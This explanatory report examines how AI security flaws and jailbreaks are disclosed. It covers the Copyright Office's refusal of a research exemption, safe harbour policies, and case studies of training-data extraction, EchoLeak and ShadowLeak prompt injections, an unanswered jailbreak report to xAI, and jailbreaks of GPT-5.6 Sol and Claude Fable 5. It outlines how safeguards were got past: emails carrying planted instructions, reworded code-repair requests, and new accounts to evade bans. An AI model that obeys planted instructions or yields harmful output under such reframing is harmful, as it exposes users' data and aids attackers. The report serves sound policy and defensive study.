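Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It covers computer programs as well as scrambled films. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have one, but it requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner, so it is little use for unauthorised tests on a developer's servers.

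In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters, including the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and academics including Longpre, asked for a broader exemption for "trustworthiness" research, such as tests for discrimination, toxic content and other harmful outputs. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it.

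The Office considered the research valuable and probably not an infringement of copyright. It refused mainly because it doubted that section 1201 was hindering the researchers. The researchers had named three kinds of barrier, and the Office examined how they got past each one.

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account log-in | Opening another account after a ban | The new account has valid credentials, and the log-in system works as intended |
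| Limits on the rate of requests | Spacing out requests or changing internet address | The limits restrain how often people use the system, not who gets access; spacing out requests complies with them |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | Jailbreak prompts | Countless ordinary prompts also get answers, and the system appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other |

The Office also found that the researchers' practical problems came from companies' control over their own services. An exemption would not stop a developer from closing an account or enforcing its contract. A lawyer for the copyright owners opposing the exemption made the same point at the hearing.

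The researchers had argued that fear of section 1201 deterred good work. As evidence, a joint letter from the Council and the academics in August 2024 cited the many signatures on an open letter about safe harbours (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). The Office didn't require proof of a lawsuit or a threat, but it wanted a concrete example of research that section 1201 had deterred, and found none. That test is hard to meet, because a project that nobody starts leaves little trace. But the signatories may have feared suspension or a contract claim instead, and an exemption would not have removed either fear.

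The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises the Office on exemptions, agreed with the Office about new accounts and rate limits. But it supported an exemption because it thought a jailbreak counts as circumvention when it uses a prompt to extract hidden instructions that the developer has trained the model not to reveal.

Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told the press that the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed that reasoning. The researchers didn't get the exemption, but they did get an official opinion that common jailbreaks probably don't break this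 law. The Office itself called the record behind that opinion thin, and a court could still side with the other agency. The Office also said that hacking the log-in system itself could fall under section 1201. Supporters can apply again in the next three-yearly round.

### Sexual images of children

A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children can break the law if it does. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for some kinds of content can be illegal in certain jurisdictions, even for red-teaming. In their later survey of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues call these "strict-liability cases". Under strict liability, a person can be liable whatever their intentions, though the exact offence varies between countries.

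This breaks the normal reporting procedure, in which the finder saves the evidence and sends it to the developer. Child-safety experts who advised on the 2026 survey warned that people reporting flaws might unintentionally distribute illegal material. A researcher who gets such an image by accident would be safer stopping the test and getting legal advice than attaching the image to a report or trying to reproduce it.

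Developers can offer researchers only limited protection here. Anthropic bans AI-generated material of this kind, says it will report what it detects to the authorities, and states no exception for research. Developers also can't give anyone immunity from prosecution, so Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbours for responsible testing of illegal outputs.

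### How a safe harbour can fail to apply

Anthropic promises not to sue over research done "in accordance with" a policy that excludes adversarial testing of its models, so a researcher who emails it a jailbreak may have no protection. OpenAI's safe harbour for research on model issues has a similar condition.

Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith and whether a vulnerability exists, although it generally presumes good faith if she follows the guidelines. It also has discretion over the exclusions, which could help her, because it could choose to treat a jailbreak as covered. Anthropic may change the policy at any time, but vulnerabilities that researchers have already disclosed stay under the policy in force at the time of disclosure.

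A researcher has to decide whether to run a test before she knows how the company will react. The safe harbour gives her limited help with that decision, because it is a promise that only the company interprets. She may never need it, since a company that invites jailbreak reports has little to gain from suing the people who send them.

### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

In a March 2024 paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. An open letter published with the paper made the same case to a wider audience. According to a summary by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), the letter's main points were that the public needs independent evaluation of AI, that company policies can discourage it, and that companies should offer basic protections and fairer access.

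The first commitment is a legal safe harbour. A developer would:

- promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules;
- treat that research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and give up any claim under the copyright rule against circumvention;
- waive the parts of its terms that would forbid the research;
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sued her.

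Unlike most existing safe harbours, this one would cover every kind of output the usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, which the paper calls the most important condition.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for software bugs require researchers to get the company's permission before publishing, so a fixed period would give researchers more freedom.

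The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, concerns researchers' accounts. A developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow the rules, explain and review suspensions, and restore accounts it had suspended wrongly. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. Without this commitment, a developer that had promised not to sue could still stop the research by cutting off access to the model.

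The paper suggests two ways to run the technical safe harbour. Universities, non-profits or a public body could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys, with each organisation responsible for misuse of its keys. Alternatively, the developer could keep control of access and let an independent panel review suspensions afterwards. The first method would protect researchers before they test anything, but it would favour people with the right affiliations unless the approving bodies also admitted independent researchers.

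### What has changed since 2024

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the paper describes the scope as still somewhat unclear. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy kept the sole-discretion wording that the paper had criticised. Both companies now authorise some jailbreak research through their private biological bounties, but researchers have to apply first and accept secrecy rules. Neither company offers the full technical safe harbour to outsiders in general.

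On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties take action against them. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

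The terms answer several of the criticisms from 2024. *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for customers, says that an organisation should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the organisation and the researcher can't agree, they should look to established best practice. Protection also can't be withdrawn retroactively. However, adopting the safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could display the badge without offering a reward for jailbreaks. The commitments HackerOne lists also don't include a promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

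When HackerOne launched the safe harbour text, it named no company that had adopted it. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic adopted the text, and the safe harbour field in Anthropic's bug bounty is empty. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded when CyberScoop asked for comment.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further but covers a smaller group. The code is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing or publishing, which protects the evaluators from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits.

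In return, the evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, but it may do so in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. These terms are much better for researchers than most bounty rules. But developers choose the evaluators by criteria they publish themselves, so someone they haven't chosen who finds a jailbreak can't count on the same protection.

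### Would a safe harbour shelter attackers?

Developers have a reasonable objection to a safe harbour without limits. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can send the same prompts as a researcher and claim to be one if the company notices. If the company had to keep his account open until it disproved his claim, he could keep looking for a way past the safeguards. The Copyright Office had similar doubts about an exemption for tests on other people's servers. It pointed to the risk of abuse and the cost of extra computing, which might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

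Developers can also point to outside tests they already allow under controlled conditions. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the British and American government institutes for AI testing and METR, a non-profit, among the organisations that evaluate the company's models. OpenAI vets applicants for its network of testers, some of whom work only five to ten hours a year. These arrangements reduce the risk of misuse, but the company chooses who takes part and may prefer people who are unlikely to embarrass it.

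Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that a safe harbour can depend on a user's conduct, which an investigator can review afterwards, so no one has to judge her intentions in advance. She would be protected if she reported the flaw promptly, took no more data than she needed, and respected the embargo. If she sold the method or used the answers to hurt someone, she would lose the protection, and the developer could still sue her. On this view, a malicious user would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher.

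This is a convincing reply for the legal safe harbour, because a court already judges conduct after the event. It is less convincing for protecting accounts from bans, because a later ban can't take back dangerous instructions a model has already given an attacker, and someone planning a serious crime may not care about a lawsuit. Developers therefore have good reason to insist on advance approval for the most dangerous subjects, as they do in their biological bounties. For jailbreaks that produce insults or bad financial advice, a wrong guess does much less harm, and a warning followed by a fair appeal would protect researchers at little risk to the public.

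## What happens after a flaw is reported privately?

After a researcher reports a flaw, the developer decides whether to reply, how serious the flaw is and when to fix it. In the published cases from 2023 to 2026, the outcomes range from a fix in about two months to an automated email as the only reply to a report about chemical weapons.

### Two academic attacks on commercial models

On 11 July 2023, while working on another paper, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that a certain kind of prompt made ChatGPT produce very odd text. According to his team's account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, nobody understood why until 31 July, when the researchers found long passages of the output in a public collection of training text. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company, and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft.

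In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report recovering more than ten thousand passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200. The output often included real people's contact details. After the usual 90-day disclosure period, the researchers published the whole method and 100 of the longest passages, writing that they believed it was now safe to share the finding.

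The wait carried some risk, because other people were close to the same discovery. In early August several researchers independently found that the prompt produced odd text, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but they didn't realise the text was training data. Anyone who had worked that out could have started collecting personal details months before the public heard of the leak.

It is less clear what OpenAI changed. Security Affairs reported that OpenAI had either trained ChatGPT to refuse the prompt or filtered it out. But the researchers describe those only as steps a company could take, and don't record which, if any, OpenAI took. They argue that either step would block one attack but leave the underlying vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised part of its training text. A different prompt might still extract that text.

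Their later paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), fits this warning. It describes two attacks that recover thousands of training examples, while the 2023 paper described one such attack. A developer may have time to block an attack during a 90-day embargo, but not to remove the flaw behind it.

Several of the same researchers worked more closely with OpenAI on another attack. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a commercial model's last layer, which converts its internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. They extracted the whole layer from two older OpenAI models for under $20. They saw no immediate practical consequences, but nobody had previously stolen precise information about the inside of a deployed model of this type.

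The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything, and they chose five models because they could get permission only for those. After OpenAI confirmed the results were correct, the researchers deleted the data. They also warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked there.

Carlini and colleagues don't say how long their embargo lasted. They published in March 2024, after OpenAI and Google had changed their programming interfaces to stop the attack or make it more expensive. Their publication date therefore depended on a fix, whereas Nasr's team had waited a set period. At OpenAI's request, Carlini's team withheld the size of the layer in two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, but they published it for three older models that OpenAI was already phasing out. Readers lost little from the omission because they could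 still study the method and check it on models whose sizes are public.

A second team found the same vulnerability at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues cite this as a reason to publish, because attackers are also likely to find an attack that is easy to identify.

These researchers were unusually well placed to get developers' attention. Nasr and Carlini both worked at Google DeepMind, and one co-author of the 2024 paper worked at OpenAI. A researcher without such connections who asked OpenAI for permission to steal part of a model might have received a different answer.

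### Prompt injections in Copilot and ChatGPT

In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security found a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send a user an email that made Copilot leak confidential information from her files without her clicking anything. Aim called it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft the same month.

Microsoft tried a fix in April but found more security problems around the flaw in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), which draws largely on an interview with Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the completed repair to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Aim published the full attack, and the flaw received a public identifier, CVE-2025-32711.

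Gruss called the five months from discovery to publication "on the (very) high side". He said the flaw was so new that Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain it to them. Novelty is only part of the explanation, because Microsoft had dealt with a similar flaw in Copilot the year before. In that attack, an email made the assistant gather private information and hide it in a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) dates the discovery to February 2024 and the fix to July, also about five months. EchoLeak was new in that, unlike the earlier attack, it did not require the victim to click the link.

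Aim decided to wait until Microsoft had completely fixed the flaw. Under Project Zero's 90-day limit, Aim could have published in April or on 1 May at the latest, probably before the repair was complete. Readers could then have used the method against Copilot's customers. The longer wait protected those customers but kept the makers of similar assistants uninformed. Gruss thought agents from other companies might have the same weakness, and he hoped publication would make those companies "wake up". Aim also had a commercial reason to stress the wider danger, since it was offering temporary protections to clients who used other agents.

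Microsoft reported that nobody had used EchoLeak against its customers. Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm, which is plausible but rests on Microsoft's own statement. Victims could not easily have noticed the attack, because it left no visible sign that data had leaked.

Even with a CVE, experts disagreed about how serious EchoLeak was. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported a "critical" score of 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that Microsoft assigned this score, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 7.5, or "high".

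The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a comparable flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when users connected it to Gmail. OpenAI learned of ShadowLeak in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, much faster than EchoLeak was fixed. But it did not acknowledge the fix until September, so an embargo that ends when the developer confirms a fix can last weeks longer than the flaw itself.

ShadowLeak sent data out from OpenAI's servers, so a company's own security software might not detect it. Customers depended on OpenAI to find and stop the leak. OpenAI also seldom issues CVEs for flaws on its own servers, so customers can't count on a public record like the one for EchoLeak.

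Both companies could close the data's escape route without making their models immune to planted instructions. Gruss thinks a lasting solution requires a redesign because agents process trusted and untrusted text together. As with the ChatGPT leak, "fixed" here means the known attack no longer works.

### An unanswered report to xAI

In October 2025, MATS research manager Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to safety@x.ai, the address xAI gives for such reports. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. In one, which was redacted, the model gave clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclosed in August 2026 that he had received only an automated reply.

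This is Barton-Cooper's own account, and it doesn't establish that xAI ignored his report. An employee may have read the email and blocked the jailbreak without replying. But he had no way to learn whether the right team had received it. The essay doesn't say whether the jailbreak still works, and the public can't find out whether xAI fixed the flaw. xAI does assess ordinary bug bounty reports quickly, so it has staff who can answer outsiders.

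Barton-Cooper waited far longer than 90 days and then published only the fact that he had sent the report. xAI had set no publication rule, but he and Gleave oppose posting powerful jailbreaks before a fix. Someone who finds an ordinary bug can pressure a slow vendor by setting a publication date. But a responsible person can't credibly threaten to publish a finding that helps people build chemical weapons, so the developer has less reason to hurry.

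The essay suggests that companies may stay silent because they fear being sued. It quotes legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. As further evidence that developers worry about liability, it mentions that OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm from AI, but later stopped supporting it.

None of this shows why xAI didn't answer. Ignoring a report might not even help a company in court, since the email is a record that it was warned. A neglected mailbox or a shortage of staff would explain the silence just as well, and the essay acknowledges that either may have contributed.

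### Google's refusal of jailbreak reports

Google declines all jailbreak reports to its reward programme and directs the people who send them to the feedback tools in its products. It says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and doesn't claim that jailbreaks are intended behaviour.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but she gets no acknowledgement and can't track her report. She can also report unlawful content through a legal form, where Google warns that it may take no action. Both tools let her flag a particular answer, but neither lets her explain how a jailbreak works. A Google employee who received only the answer would have to work out the jailbreak method before blocking it.

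The two authors also dispute Google's reason. They write that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if Google is right that making a model reliably resistant takes years, it could block the reported class in the meantime, but it would need the reports to do so.

### Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, worked much more closely with OpenAI. The two ran several rounds of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release on 9 July 2026. AISI reported the jailbreaks it found, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response.

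AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, according to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software bugs and writing programs to exploit them. AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks didn't seem to make the model less capable.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI published this outcome itself, along with AISI's warning, but withheld the methods. It also didn't say how many jailbreaks there were or when each was reported, so readers can't calculate how long each fix took.

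The system card describes hours of work by AISI on a jailbreak, in tests that began before the model's release. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of security flaws, announced the launch under a headline saying that AISI had found universal jailbreaks "within hours", which a reader might take to mean within hours of the release.

AISI's testers also had advantages that a criminal would lack. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policy, follow the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and see at once how the safety classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer to find a universal jailbreak, but could then use it for the same kinds of long tasks.

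A developer can stop one attack without ruling out others. In its own tests, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched on, the best jailbreak it found let the model solve 10 per cent of the tasks in a set of security exercises. After further work on the safeguards, the same jailbreak let it solve none. However, AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in every round.

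The previous model, GPT-5.5, had a similar weakness. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes the same set of safeguards for the versions of GPT-5.6 released in August 2026 as in July, though OpenAI may have improved individual safeguards without announcing it.

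### Disputes over severity and timing

Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has more contacts at the developers than most finders. FAR.AI tests models before release for several developers, including OpenAI, and after release for governments. It has found universal jailbreaks in models from all the frontier developers. Even so, Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but "contest severity", decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee they will act on a finding. They have also had to approach personal contacts at the companies to get attention for findings, which most researchers can't do.

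Gleave knows directly how developers respond through FAR.AI's work. He also has an interest in the outcome, because FAR.AI tests models and may get more work if developers have to take outside findings more seriously. But FAR.AI could also lose work by publicly criticising companies that use its services, which makes his complaint somewhat more credible. The essay doesn't name the developers or give dates, so outsiders can't judge who was right in these disputes.

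OpenAI had described its own procedure less than four weeks earlier, in the GPT-5.6 system card, so it was not replying to Gleave. The company says it reproduces, blocks and retests jailbreaks as people report them. Four private organisations began testing on 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the launch on 9 July. If so, none of those repairs took more than about five weeks. OpenAI doesn't name the four, so it is unclear whether FAR.AI was among them.

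Both accounts may be accurate, because a developer can fix every finding it considers serious and still disagree with a tester about which findings are serious. According to the system card, OpenAI first requires testers to show that a jailbreak works on several examples. It then tries the jailbreak on longer tasks and gives the highest priority to jailbreaks that keep working throughout. OpenAI is less worried about a jailbreak that works on only one task, because it thinks a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that the effort required would rise exponentially if an attacker needed a new jailbreak for every exchange.

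How quickly an attack gets harder as steps are added depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If a single refusal ends the attack, perhaps because OpenAI closes the account, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. If the attacker can keep retrying, finishing takes about 56 attempts on average, which is hardly an obstacle. A developer who expects to ban the attacker and a tester who expects the attacker to retry could honestly rate the same jailbreak very differently.

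With a published rating scale, they could at least use the same criteria when they disagree. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published one for cyber jailbreaks, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome. They want it extended to other catastrophic risks, because developers grade reports about biological weapons by rubrics that outsiders often can't see.

### The cases side by side

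| Flaw | Reported | Developer's response | Fix | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data in ChatGPT | 30 August 2023 | OpenAI discussed the attack with the finders | No official account of the change | Full method and examples, on 28 November 2023 |
| Last layer of OpenAI models | Before March 2024 | OpenAI gave permission and confirmed the results | OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before publication | Method, in March 2024; two model sizes withheld |
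| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Microsoft worked on a fix and rated the flaw critical | First attempt in April 2025, completed in May | Full method and a CVE, on 11 June 2025 |
| ShadowLeak in ChatGPT | June 2025 | OpenAI acknowledged the fix in September | Early August 2025 | How the attack worked |
| Universal jailbreak sent to xAI | October 2025 | Automated reply | None known | Existence of the report, on 3 August 2026; method withheld |
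| Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol | In rounds, before and up to 9 July 2026 | OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks | Known jailbreaks addressed by launch; AISI expects similar ones | Existence and AISI's warning, on 9 July 2026; methods withheld |

The first four flaws let an attacker extract data, and their finders published how the attacks worked. The two jailbreaks help people cause harm outside the system, so their finders and OpenAI kept the methods private. This difference makes sense because a description of EchoLeak mostly helps defenders once the flaw is repaired, while a variant of a blocked jailbreak may still produce instructions for a weapon. But secrecy also makes developers' claims about jailbreak repairs harder for outsiders to check, and those are the repairs whose failure could do the most damage.

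### Reports that stay private

These cases are a small fraction of all reports, so they can't be used to estimate the average repair time or the share of reports that developers fix. OpenAI's security bounty alone has paid for hundreds of vulnerabilities, and the public knows nothing about nearly all of them. The NDAs for Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties also keep secret the reports that would reveal most about how the two companies handle dangerous jailbreaks.

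Even without NDAs, published cases make developers look more diligent than they are, because many finders wait for a fix before they publish. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports and fixes 30 of the flaws. If ten of the finders whose flaws were fixed publish, and only one of the other 70 does, then ten of the 11 public cases will involve a fixed flaw, although the developer fixed fewer than a third of them overall. The xAI report is public only because Barton-Cooper decided to write about it after months of silence.

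A declined report usually produces no fix, CVE or official notice, so the public hears of it only if the finder complains. Some finders never send a report. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report, and they think the resulting confusion adds to the number of jailbreaks people post on social media.

The sample may also exaggerate delays, because few researchers would write a paper about a flaw that a developer fixed in two days. Developers don't publish how many reports they receive, how many they decline or how long they take to handle the rest, so nobody outside the companies can tell how far this offsets the missing failures.

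## What happens when a flaw becomes public or reaches a government first?

Within three days of releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic faced two claims that outsiders had got past the model's safeguards. The jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator made one publicly, and Anthropic denied it. The other came from Amazon's researchers, in a report that reached the US government, which imposed export controls a day later. The claims concern different techniques, though press accounts sometimes merge them, and Anthropic attributes the controls to Amazon's report alone.

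### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's denial

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model that finds and exploits software bugs better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, and made Fable 5 available to everyone else. Anthropic set Fable 5's safety classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

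Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, that the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. None had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually. It also expected people to find narrower ones.

Within days, Pliny said he had used several AI agents to make Fable 5 produce harmful material about hacking and chemistry, and he later published what he described as the model's standing instructions, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic did not confirm that the instructions were genuine, and it replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic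 Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports the company's more specific argument that the technique had not bypassed the safety classifiers.

Pliny and Anthropic could both have been right. The classifiers screen for particular dangerous uses, and the model's own training is a separate safeguard. If Pliny's prompts got answers that the classifiers were never meant to block, he had made the model misbehave while the classifiers worked as designed. Readers had little way to tell whether this had happened, because Anthropic published its detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should block only after the model returned in July. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Pliny's examples either. Schneier (2026), a cryptographer whose blog is widely read in security, nevertheless treated it as settled in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone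 had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

Better evidence comes from 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, which ran a catalogue of known attacks against three of Anthropic's models. It counted 130 working jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and at least 11 in Fable 5, where the suspension cut testing short. Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than those of the earlier models, but some jailbreaks still worked, as Anthropic had predicted. The count does not measure how dangerous any of the 11 was.

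### Amazon's report and the directive

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described a jailbreak, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's only public account is a spokesperson's statement that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details, which leaves open whether Amazon or the government made the first contact.

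Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and President Trump approved the measure soon after, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both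 models down, and provided no details of the threat.

Both accounts may be partly true, since officials could have spent hours demanding a withdrawal without showing Anthropic the report. The accounts don't establish whether Anthropic understood the flaw and had a chance to fix it.

The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

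In its statement that evening, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to consist mainly of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive, and it described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if governments recalled models over jailbreaks like this.

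The government may have had other reasons. The Executive Brief repeats a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak. This would explain the haste, but it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion. CyberScoop reported that claims by Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher" had alarmed the administration, and 0DIN blames Pliny's post for the suspension. Pliny may have added to the alarm, but Sacks described the source of the jailbreak as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which fits Amazon but not Pliny.

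### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, in a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

Moussouris described the experiment in a Luta Security post of 14 June, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

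Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair a bug, explain the repair and write a test for it. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. In Fortune's (2026) slightly different summary, she held that the jailbreak was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it.

On 30 June Anthropic gave a fuller description than it had on the night of the directive, acknowledging that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. This code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris described, since an obvious way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it fails. An attacker could also use such a script on any computer whose owner had not yet installed the repair.

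Anthropic also repeated the work on weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is. Because Amazon's researchers used known and planted bugs, their experiment could not show whether the same request would also make Fable 5 find bugs that no weaker model could find. Finding out would require trying the technique on much harder code, and Anthropic has not described such a test. An official who worried about what else the technique might make the model do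 was not necessarily misreading the report.

Security professionals mostly took Anthropic's side. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The group asked them to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. The letter had 54 signatories at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, and later more than 100, according to SC Media. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review.

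The letter shows how much defenders valued the model, but it was not a review of Amazon's findings. Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper.

| Claim | Made by | Check by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny's prompts jailbroke Fable 5 | Pliny | None published; Anthropic disputes it |
| A reworded request made Fable 5 find and fix flaws it had refused to look for | Amazon's researchers | Moussouris read the report and confirmed what it contained; she did not describe rerunning the tests |
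| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | Moussouris and the letter's signatories agree, but published no tests |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases | Anthropic | A US government body tested the new safeguards but published no figure |
| A group linked to China had used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources | None published |

### The new classifier and the return

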